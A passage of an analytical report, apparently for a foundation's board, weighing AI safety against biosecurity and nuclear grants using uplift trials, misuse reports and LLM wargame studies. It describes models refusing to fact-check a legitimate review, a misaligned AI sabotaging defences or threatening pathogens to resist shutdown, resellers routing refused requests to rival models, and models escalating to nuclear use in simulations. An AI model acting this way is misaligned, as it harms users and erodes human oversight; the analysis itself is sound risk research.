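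Another commenter proposed a middle position, in which AI removes perhaps 50–90% of the expected value of other work. That would justify moving a lot of money even if no work became useless. Clatterbuck accepted that AI could take "chunks" out of a project's value, but didn't want to replace one blanket rule with another. The effect differs from project to project, and AI makes some projects more valuable.

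The whole exchange fits into one inequality. Let V be the good a grant would do if AI made no difference, r the fraction of V that remains once AI is taken into account, and A the good the same money would do in AI work. The grant is the better choice if:

r × V > A

AI undercuts the grant if r is close to zero. It outweighs the grant if r is well above zero but r × V is still less than A. If V is 10 and A is 4, the grant is still worth more than A when AI removes half its value, leaving 5, but not when AI removes 70%, leaving 3. The break-even discount is 60%, so the middle position could support either choice in this example.

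Clatterbuck is right that each project needs its own estimate of r, but her critic is also right that r alone can't settle the matter. The article omits an estimate of A by design.

### Cotra's comparison of AI and biology

Ajeya Cotra (2025), then a colleague of Snyder-Beattie's, is one of the few people to put numbers on the comparison. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, a short online post, she put existential risk at roughly 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, which makes AI about 7 to 30 times as important. She still thought that a number of generalists, people good at operations, analysis and getting things done, should probably leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity.

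Her reason was that biosecurity is much more neglected and has plenty of straightforward work left to do. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people work full-time on strategies that would cover the worst biological cases, and his team thinks its plan could cut the risk by at least half. Taking the middle of Cotra's ranges, that would lower biological risk from 2% to 1%, and AI work would do as much good by lowering AI risk from 25% to 24%. The comparison therefore depends on which reduction is easier to achieve. Snyder-Beattie was recruiting for the plan at the time, which is some reason to discount his optimism.

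Cotra was largely deferring to Snyder-Beattie on the 1–3% figure, so it is closer to one person's estimate than two people's. She guessed that it includes people who use AI to invent worse pathogens and then release them, deliberately or by accident, but excludes a misaligned AI that uses bioweapons to take over. The figure already allows for short timelines, so if the foundation's staff used it and applied a further discount for a short window, they would be counting short timelines twice.

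The philosopher David Thorstad replied that there is very little evidence for existential risk from biology and that nobody had given him a plausible example. Snyder-Beattie offered the example of mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules and which immune systems might fail to recognise. But he told 80,000 Hours that his estimate of the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria had fallen from 1–2% to perhaps 0.25%, because nearly all the scientists involved now oppose making them. His best-known example accounts for at most a quarter of the 1–3%, and the rest depends on threats he described less precisely, partly for good security reasons.

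Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, made a different objection, that comparing percentages ignores the value of steering AI towards a better future, and perhaps also the risk that a small group uses it to seize power. Cotra answered that anyone moved by those concerns and suited to the work has a much stronger reason to stay in AI. But most generalists in the field work on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, and she thought the comparison with biology was fair for them.

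### If biodefence also hinders an AI takeover

The 1–3% figure excludes AI takeovers, so it omits the benefit of biodefence in making a takeover harder. An AI can't catch a disease, so a pathogen is an attractive weapon for it, or an attractive threat if humans are trying to shut it down. Snyder-Beattie thinks good defences could make pathogens less appealing to an AI, a strategy known as deterrence by denial.

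Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, worked out the idea in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI kills almost everyone with pathogens that spread unnoticed. Buterin thinks cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, they would cut it by a factor of 18 if their effects are independent. A measles patient in a population without immunity infects about 15 people. An 18-fold cut would bring that below one, so an outbreak would die out. An AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

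Buterin lists several conditions, including that the AI must not control everyone's security forces or be able to hack every country's defences at once. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) doubted that the world would meet them. He argued that if the only superintelligences are misaligned, they will be the ones developing the defensive technology, and they can quietly leave out whatever would stop them. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski added that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that humans can think of.

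Tom Davidson, another researcher, was more hopeful because a company could ask human experts for the best defensive ideas and check whether its AI had failed to suggest any of them. Kokotajlo expected such omissions to look like ordinary disagreements about priorities, so too few people would become suspicious.

The sabotage objection mostly concerns defences that nobody has built yet. For example, an AI can't sabotage the design of a respirator that has been in a warehouse since 2027. Demski's objection applies to both old and new defences, because an AI that can't use a pathogen may use another method.

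How much this adds depends on how often the AI can succeed by other means when a bioweapons attack is blocked. Suppose a fifth of a 25% AI risk, or five percentage points, involves bioweapons, and the defences block a quarter of those attacks. If every blocked attack means a failed takeover, the defences remove 1.25 points of AI risk. If the AI still succeeds after four out of five blocked attacks, they remove only 0.25. Adding the one point they remove from ordinary biological risk gives a total of between 1.25 and 2.25 points. To match that, AI work would have to cut AI risk by 5–9%, compared with 4% when only ordinary biological risk is counted.

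Cotra expected the adjustment to be modest, since bioweapons are only one path to takeover. But the adjustment reverses part of the pessimists' argument, because a higher chance of misaligned AI is a reason to spend more on defences that would hinder a takeover.

### One cause or a portfolio

Some longtermists, who believe most moral value lies in the future, say no other cause compares with AI. They argue that spreading resources across several causes makes sense only if the causes are comparable or if extra money in the best one soon achieves much less. They think AI is so important that it would remain the best choice even after returns had fallen a long way.

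This view holds only if the other risks are tiny. Its defenders argue that a pandemic or nuclear war might kill 99% of people but almost certainly not everyone, and that a thousand survivors might be enough for humanity to recover. Critics reply that a collapse could ruin the long-run future even if people survived it. If a collapse had a 10% chance of doing so, each percentage point of collapse risk would add a tenth of a point of existential risk. The view also holds only if most people can do useful AI work, which is doubtful for an expert on missile treaties.

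Clatterbuck and her co-author favour a mix of causes to hedge against being wrong about AI and to preserve expertise. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify a mix. If every extra dollar achieved as much as the last, a donor who wanted to do the most expected good would put everything into the cause that looked best, however unsure they were. The argument for a mix works only if returns fall as spending grows, or if the donor will accept less expected good in exchange for a smaller chance of achieving nothing.

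The key question is therefore how fast returns fall as a cause receives more money, and nobody seems to know the answer. In *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?*, Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025) asked what people would want to know before giving away $20 million. One reader wanted to know how much less each cause would achieve with its next $10 million, $50 million or $500 million.

If each doubling of a field's size brings the same benefit, as is commonly assumed, the value of one more worker is proportional to the risk divided by the number of people already working on it. Suppose the risk is 25% from AI and 2% from biology, and both problems are equally easy to make progress on. An extra person then does more good in biosecurity once AI has more than 12.5 times as many people. If 100 people work on the worst biological risks, that threshold is 1,250 people in AI. Across Cotra's full ranges,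 it is between about 670 and 3,000.

Nuclear work is harder to justify by this measure. On Ord's figures, AI work would need 100 times as many people as nuclear work before nuclear work became the better choice. The case for the nuclear grants has to rest on catastrophes short of extinction, on the harm a nuclear war would do to the AI transition, or on skills that don't transfer to AI work.

The value of a grant also depends on what other donors fund. One commenter had the impression that funding for existential risks other than AI had fallen dramatically while global poverty funding had held steady. Clatterbuck suggested this might be because donors fund AI, pandemics and nuclear war from one fixed budget, so every dollar for AI comes out of the other two. If returns fall with spending, those cuts make the next pandemic or nuclear grant more valuable.

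But Cotra's advice was about careers, and money may be less scarce than people. *AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more* reports that people at the frontier of biosecurity have a clear plan and available funding, but lack entrepreneurial people who can run a big project on their own. It favours sending the next three to five such people who are undecided into biology instead of AI. If that shortage persists, the foundation may do more good by finding and backing someone to start a respirator organisation than by giving the same sum to a project that already has enough money.

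## Judging how much of biological risk depends on AI

The case for tying biosecurity grants to AI depends on how much danger AI adds. There have been no AI-assisted pandemics to count, but researchers can measure how much AI helps people with little training do hard biology tasks (called "uplift"). Since 2025, several teams have done this by comparing people who had AI with people who had only the internet.

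### Novices in the laboratory

The largest trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to teach themselves skills needed to build a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff supplied equipment and materials but no instructions, and the scientists who graded the results did not know who had used AI.

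Few participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79, which taken at face value means AI made people slightly less likely to finish.

The 95% confidence interval for that ratio of 0.79 runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are roughly consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. Only nine people finished in all, so chance could easily have changed the result. Two more finishers in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

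The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were much lower, which made the trial too small. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only 36% of the time. The result therefore makes a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models very unlikely, but it is consistent both with no benefit and with a doubling of a novice's odds.

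More people succeeded at the individual tasks, so those comparisons are a little more informative. In Active Site's summary, 69% of people with AI grew the cells, against 55% without. For virus production the figures were 18% and 12%, and for DNA assembly 16% and 18%. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The earlier interval, which was for completing all three core tasks, has the same upper end by coincidence.

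Modest gains on individual tasks could compound for someone who has to complete several. If each of three independent tasks became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would become 2.7 times as likely. The trial did not show this compounding. The same statistical model estimates that success at all three core tasks was only 1.3 times as likely with AI, perhaps because AI gave no clear help with DNA assembly.

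A much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States points in the same direction. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

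After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the other group, although its account of the attempts adds up to two. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, so the pilot is a poor guide to how well people would do alone. Its most useful observation may be about how AI fails. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

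### Tests at a computer

AI's uplift looks much larger on computer-based tasks than on hands-on lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. They spent up to 13 hours on the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

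Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The AI models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

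A larger study found a much smaller effect. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 non-experts for *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The volunteers wrote attack plans for a fictional terrorist, with or without an unreleased AI model, and specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model. About 140 of the volunteers wrote plans for biological attacks.

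Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. Radiological weapons were the only type to show material uplift, so biological weapons showed none. A real but modest improvement could fail this test. The biological scenario also involved a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted at least 100 casualties, which is far smaller than a pandemic. Still, the specialists gave the AI-assisted biological plans only about a 7% chance of delivering the weapon.

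*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That fits most of these results, but not those of the Amazon study, which involved no laboratory work. The kind of computer task seems to matter too. Zhang and colleagues mostly set questions with definite answers, which AI is very good at, whereas a complete attack plan has many parts and can fail because of one bad part.

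### Why AI helped so little at the bench

Clumsiness can't fully explain the Active Site result, although a common explanation is that novices are too clumsy to benefit from good advice. Suppose 20% of novices have a workable plan without AI and 80% have one with it, and one in ten of those with a workable plan can carry it out. Success then rises from 2% to 8%, a fourfold uplift. Clumsiness makes uplift harder to detect, because few people succeed in either group, but it doesn't reduce the ratio unless AI users are clumsier than the rest. If the AI in the trial had given people much better plans, more of them should have finished.

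The transcripts suggest that the AI often gave participants bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes what researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, found when they reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the DNA assembly task, where participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before doing any work by hand. AI should have been good at this step because choosing only requires analysis.

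The original trial recorded 56 of the 77 AI users as choosing correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA, then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 41%.

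These numbers allow a rough guess at the effect of better advice. Of the 77 AI users, 60 got far enough to request materials. If all 60 had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, roughly 1.8 times the internet-only group's 18%. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who saw through bad advice may also have been better at lab work.

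Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the trial and handle badly worded questions much better. The 2025 result therefore probably underestimates what a novice could do with AI now.

### The dispute over hands-on skill

Biologists often say that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If they are right, AI advice alone can't turn a novice into a competent virologist. Romero-Severson and colleagues roughly agree, and think that untrained people are held back more often by a lack of skill than by a lack of knowledge. Some findings from Hong and colleagues' trial support this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. The AI users' faith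 in AI also fell between the second week and the eighth, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio reply that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They think a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a protocol and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, they estimate, and learning to work out why an experiment has failed in an undocumented way takes years. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so the difficulty of the advanced ones offers little protection.

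They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that 7,500 students enter a genetic engineering competition each year, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. This shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. It is weaker evidence that someone could learn it alone and in secret, because most of those students had teachers.

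The Active Site trial offers evidence for both sides. Its designers expected growing human cells to be hard, since people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. But about 94% of participants failed to finish the core tasks, even with up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory and no need to buy materials or hide their work.

If basic skills are easy to learn without AI, then unaided novices were always closer to success than people assumed, which raises the estimate of AI-independent risk. AI adds a lot to the risk only if novices still lack something it can supply, such as a correct plan. Someone could agree with everything Jia and colleagues say about skill and still conclude that attacks are rare mainly because very few people want to carry them out.

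### The missing trial of 2026 models

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. In a post for METR, one of the Active Site trial's authors explains that such evidence arrives late because AI companies typically release a model days or weeks after finishing it, while a trial takes months. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. The author wants a new trial about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and adding another AI model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

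Repeating the trial at that price would take about a fifth of the foundation's annual biosecurity budget, though other donors or AI companies might share the cost. It would be worth the money if the board would otherwise debate AI's importance using 2025 data. Staffing the trial may be harder than funding it, since the first one occupied a team of four for more than a year.

Forecasts are a poor substitute. Parry and colleagues asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's result before it was known. The median forecast was that 27% of AI users would finish, but only 5% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%. After seeing the result, the forecasters expected 7% to finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected. They knew that mid-2025 models had failed to help, but they made their new forecasts months before Rodriguez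 and colleagues traced part of that failure to mistakes that newer models avoid.

### People who already have the skills

All these studies tested people with little biology training. A trained virologist starts much closer to a dangerous result and is more likely to notice bad advice, so a small uplift might matter more. Uplift for experts is also harder to study. METR's author notes that researchers would have to recruit teams of experts, decide what counts as success at something nobody has done before, and take more care with whatever the experts discover.

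The best public evidence on skilled users comes from Anthropic's own records. Its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which scientists used the company's Claude models for work that could support biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

| The user's project | What Anthropic's safeguards did | What Claude contributed |
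|---|---|---|
| Grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Blocked the requests, but the platform that resold access to Claude could send refused requests to a rival's model | Later, editing of the project's research documents |
| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the user on Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design |
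| Grant application on how poxviruses evade immunity | Let the work through, since it aimed to weaken the virus | A complete draft in about an hour |
| Catalogue of venom toxins, with software to optimise them, mainly for new medicines | Let most of the work through | Help with both the catalogue and the software |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Let most of the work through | Help with the research and with progress reports that were deliberately vague about which toxins it covered |

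The toxin projects passed because Anthropic designed its filters mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. A filter can't easily tell whether an expert who redesigns a toxin wants a painkiller or a poison.

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic is more cautious, and neither claims that the scientists meant harm nor treats the cases as evidence of an imminent threat made worse by Claude. When it checked 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

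Anthropic's reading fits the published evidence better. None of the cases includes a weapon or a stated plan to make one. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much Claude sped up the scientists' work. Weber may know more than the public does, but outsiders can't check his claim while the institutions remain anonymous. Still, the lack of visible intent is only mildly reassuring. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research, so if they had used a chatbot, their logs would have looked innocent too.

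The cases are stronger evidence about access to the models. Scientists at state-linked institutions want American AI models enough to hide their location and use resellers. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, its operator was back within days. A grant that relies on AI companies to keep determined states away from their models is therefore risky. The safeguards did better at limiting the help people got, since the bird flu researcher spent weeks with models that could offer little beyond clerical help.

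For now, AI probably increases the risk from such laboratories only slightly, because they already have virologists, equipment and money. Two of the five cases include a grant application, which a competent scientist can write without help. AI's effect could grow as models do more of the research.

### Agents that run design software

AI agents can now operate specialised biological software. People used to distinguish two dangers from AI. Chatbots would help novices do what experts could already do, while design tools trained on biological data would help experts make something worse than anything in nature. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that this distinction is breaking down. An agent that can run a design tool makes it available to people who couldn't have used it themselves, and lets an expert test far more designs.

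Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a RAND team has been studying how AI agents lower the expertise needed to make a bioweapon. In the same week, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, a useful step towards new drugs.

Data may limit how far this goes. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and would cost perhaps $50,000 now. The protein database it learned from took decades and about $12 billion to build. If dangerous design tools need data of that kind, better coding agents won't add much. Righetti and colleagues think data is probably a strong constraint, but they remain quite uncertain and say it may limit progress in some areas of biology and not in others.

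A grant to keep the most dangerous new datasets out of public circulation could therefore become more valuable as AI agents improve. Checks on DNA orders could too, because a design on a computer can't harm anyone until someone makes it.

### From uplift to outbreaks

Even a perfect measurement of uplift wouldn't show how likely a catastrophe is. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a long review by a University of Virginia data scientist with about 15 years in and around biodefence, covers the gap between what the tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. After a novice passes a test, an outbreak still requires someone to want to cause one, obtain the materials, avoid the police and release something that spreads. AI might affect each of those steps differently.

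The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey went directly from AI uplift to the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in a single estimate. They raised their estimate of that risk from 0.3% to 0.7% for a scenario in which 25% of AI users finished the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without AI. A fivefold uplift therefore increased the estimated risk only about 2.3 times.

That could make sense if a third of the 0.3% comes from would-be attackers held back only by a lack of laboratory skill. If that third grows in proportion to novices' success rate and the rest stays the same, a fivefold uplift would make the total risk 2.3 times as large. A tenfold uplift, from 5% to 50%, would make it 4 times as large, close to the 4.3 times in the forecasters' own answer. They answered roughly as if two-thirds of the risk had nothing to do with novices' skills. Much of that two-thirds presumably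 comes from laboratory accidents and from people who are already trained.

A multiplier like this can be turned into AI's share of the risk. Let B be the AI-independent risk and m the factor by which AI multiplies it. The total is then mB, and AI has added mB − B. Dividing what AI adds by the total gives its share:

(m − 1) / m

If AI doubles the risk, m is 2 and the share of the risk that depends on AI is one half. The table applies the formula to several possible results of a new trial. The first row uses the 11% success rate that forecasters expect by 2030, with the risk interpolated linearly between their risk estimates for success rates of 5% and 25%.

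| Assumption | Annual risk | m | AI's share | AI-independent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% of AI users finish | 0.42% | 1.4 | 29% | 71% |
| AI exactly doubles the risk | 0.6% | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% of AI users finish | 0.7% | 2.3 | 57% | 43% |
| 50% of AI users finish | 1.3% | 4.3 | 77% | 23% |

The AI-independent risk is 0.3% in every row. Its share falls only because the total grows, so a trustee should not take the last row as evidence that the old threats have faded. An existing project that removes a tenth of the AI-independent risk still lowers annual risk by 0.03 percentage points.

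These shares are rough. The 0.3% baseline already includes whatever today's AI contributes. If that contribution is a tenth of the baseline, the AI-independent risk is 0.27%, and AI's share in the third row rises from 57% to 61%. Forecasters would also take a startling trial result as evidence that AI was advancing quickly in general, so some of the increase they gave may have little to do with novices in laboratories. The question also leaves out natural pandemics, and including them would lower AI's share of the total.

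AI's share of biological risk matters for grants because a safeguard on AI models can reduce only the risk that AI adds, while a respirator protects people from an outbreak whatever its cause. If AI doubles the risk, its share is half, and a safeguard has to remove 20% of the AI-added risk to do as much good as a respirator programme that removes 10% of the total. If AI's share is 29%, the safeguard has to remove about 35% of the AI-added risk, and if it is 77%, about 13%.

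Safeguards also hinder honest users. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, so he went back to checking them by hand.

On present evidence, the staff could reasonably plan for AI to account for 30% to 60% of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak over the next few years. The lower end fits forecasts for a repeat of the trial in 2030. The upper end allows for the better advice that 2026 models give and for skilled users, whom no trial has yet tested in the lab. If a quarter of AI users in a new trial could finish the core tasks, the staff should treat 57% as their central estimate and move money towards safeguards on AI models and controls on materials. If only about 7% could, as the forecasters expect for 2026, most of the biosecurity budget should stay with defences that would be worth buying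 even without AI.

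## Judging how much of nuclear risk depends on AI

Estimates of how much AI adds to nuclear risk have to rest on incidents, simulations and reasoning about mechanisms, because nobody can run a trial like Active Site's to measure whether giving early-warning officers AI systems leads to more wars.

People who worry that AI will increase nuclear risk usually have one of five mechanisms in mind. A government could let a machine launch its nuclear weapons. It could rely on AI to warn of attacks and advise its leaders. An AI error in ordinary intelligence work could start a crisis. AI could find the submarines and mobile missiles that a country needs for retaliation. Governments could also go to war over AI itself. Some of these mechanisms require transformative AI, while a chatbot is enough for others, and that difference matters to a board that can't agree on when transformative AI will arrive.

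### AI with authority to launch

If software could order a launch by itself, a faulty sensor might start a nuclear war before anyone noticed the fault. Governments have found it fairly easy to reject giving software that power. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this a valuable first step. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said something similar, all except Israel and North Korea.

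Nearly everyone accepts the principle of human control over nuclear launches because they give up so little by accepting it. Leaders don't want to hand their most important decision to a program. A country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate hours after an attack, so it gains little from the minutes that software would save. The promise also allows AI almost everywhere else in nuclear command and control. Outsiders can't check whether a country is keeping it, because a launch system looks much the same to them whether or not a person is in charge. The 2024 statement is probably better evidence of what both governments already intended than of what they would do under pressure.

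One partial precedent for automation is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union deployed during the Cold War. It monitored for signs of a nuclear attack and, if it couldn't reach the senior leadership, automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level officer. A person still took the last step, and the system's purpose was defensive, to guarantee retaliation even if the leaders were dead. A few American analysts want the United States to build something similar.

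Schwartz and Horowitz worry about a more aggressive use of automation in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). A threat works only if the other side believes it. A government's threat to start a nuclear war with a nuclear-armed alliance is hard to believe, because retaliation would destroy that government and there is a strong norm against using nuclear weapons at all. Automation could make the threat more believable by removing a leader's chance to back down.

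In an experiment, British members of parliament and members of the general public read about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to help. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when the launch would be automatic.

In the experiment, though, people accepted that the automation was real. A real government would have to prove that it had given up control, and outsiders couldn't tell whether its leader had kept a secret off switch. If there were no off switch, the government would have to accept the risk of an accidental launch. A system with a 1% annual chance of launching by mistake would add twice as much risk as the whole 0.5% in Aldred's example. Few governments would accept that risk for a more convincing threat, though a desperate one might.

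None of this needs transformative AI. Soviet engineers came close to building an automatic launch system decades ago, and a government that wanted one could build it now. More capable AI could make the idea more tempting, because leaders might think the system was too capable to make a mistake. But the danger depends mostly on what a few leaders decide, which is hard to predict from a forecast of AI progress.

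### AI in early warning and decision support

Before a leader orders a nuclear launch, satellites and radars collect data, software merges it, officers judge whether an attack is under way, and advisers set out the options. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so all of this may have to happen in minutes. AI can help at each of these steps without breaking the promise that a human decides whether to launch.

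The main worry is automation bias, which could lead officers to act on a false alert or overlook a real attack. People develop it for sensible reasons. If a system is right 999 times in 1,000, its users learn that checking is usually a waste of time, and an officer with six minutes can't redo the analysis.

A more accurate warning system can therefore leave people less safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old system has a 10% chance each year of a serious false alarm, and officers fail to recognise one such alarm in 1,000. The chance that leaders act on a false alarm is then at most 0.01% a year. Now suppose AI cuts the chance of a false alarm to 1%, but officers come to trust the system and fail to recognise one in 50. That maximum doubles to 0.02%. AI reduces the overall risk only if it cuts false alarms by a larger factor than it raises the share that officers fail to recognise.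 A programme could estimate the second factor by running exercises with serving officers.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, thinks "human control" is too weak a test. Its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points out that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting, cyber operations and decision support in conventional wars. These uses affect how leaders detect threats and judge an enemy's intentions. If AI had assessed the threat and drafted the options, and the time to decide was so short that only AI could keep up, it isn't clear what meaningful control would be, even if a president chose freely between those options.

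The same article says that the people who build frontier models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. It says older safety checks may no longer work, because they assume that a system behaves as designed and that engineers can test it adequately. It recommends a new round of independent "fail-safe" reviews.

Scharre and Depp are less worried about the present. They think nuclear AI is clearly a lower priority at the Pentagon, where the work includes cybersecurity for nuclear communications but most effort goes into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The two accounts are more compatible than they first seem. If AI is used in intelligence analysis years before it is used in nuclear command, it influences a president's decision through the briefing, which a rule about launch authority doesn't cover.

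All of this is possible with today's AI. Faster progress would bring more AI into use sooner, but armed forces adopt new systems slowly, and the bias comes from the people who use the systems.

### Simulated crises played by language models

Several researchers have studied what advice language models would give in a nuclear crisis. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in simple wargames between invented countries, and that models used nuclear weapons in rare cases. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues presented models and national security experts with a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and the models tended to be more aggressive than the experts.

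*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most dramatic results. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

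Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule made an already extreme choice worse, and Gemini chose it once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved some concession. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, in about 7% of choices.

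Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. But Payne did not vary the deadline separately from the scenario, so the scenarios may explain part of the difference.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, got much milder results with a different method. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them on escalation, and asked eight models to pick from a short list of options. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, and the share of answers with either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23%.

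Part of the gap arises because Payne's results are counted per game. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a game counted if a model used a nuclear weapon even once. A 2% chance on each of 16 turns would give about a 28% chance per game. That is still far below 64–86%, so the rest of the gap presumably comes from the setting. Payne's models had an opponent to beat and a losing position to escape, while the other models answered single questions.

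These studies are very weak evidence about real nuclear commands, so their nuclear-use rates should not go into anyone's risk estimate. No government is known to let a chatbot choose its actions in a crisis, and a real leader has advisers, allies, and a family who would die in the war. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and they warn that a model set up with its own instructions, documents and tools might behave differently. Both studies also tested only models older than the best ones of late 2026.

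The finding on consistency is more useful. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. A staff officer who asks once sees one confident answer and can't tell whether another run would have differed. Asking five times takes little extra effort, so this is one of the few problems in the field with an easy partial fix.

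### The Chinese ship

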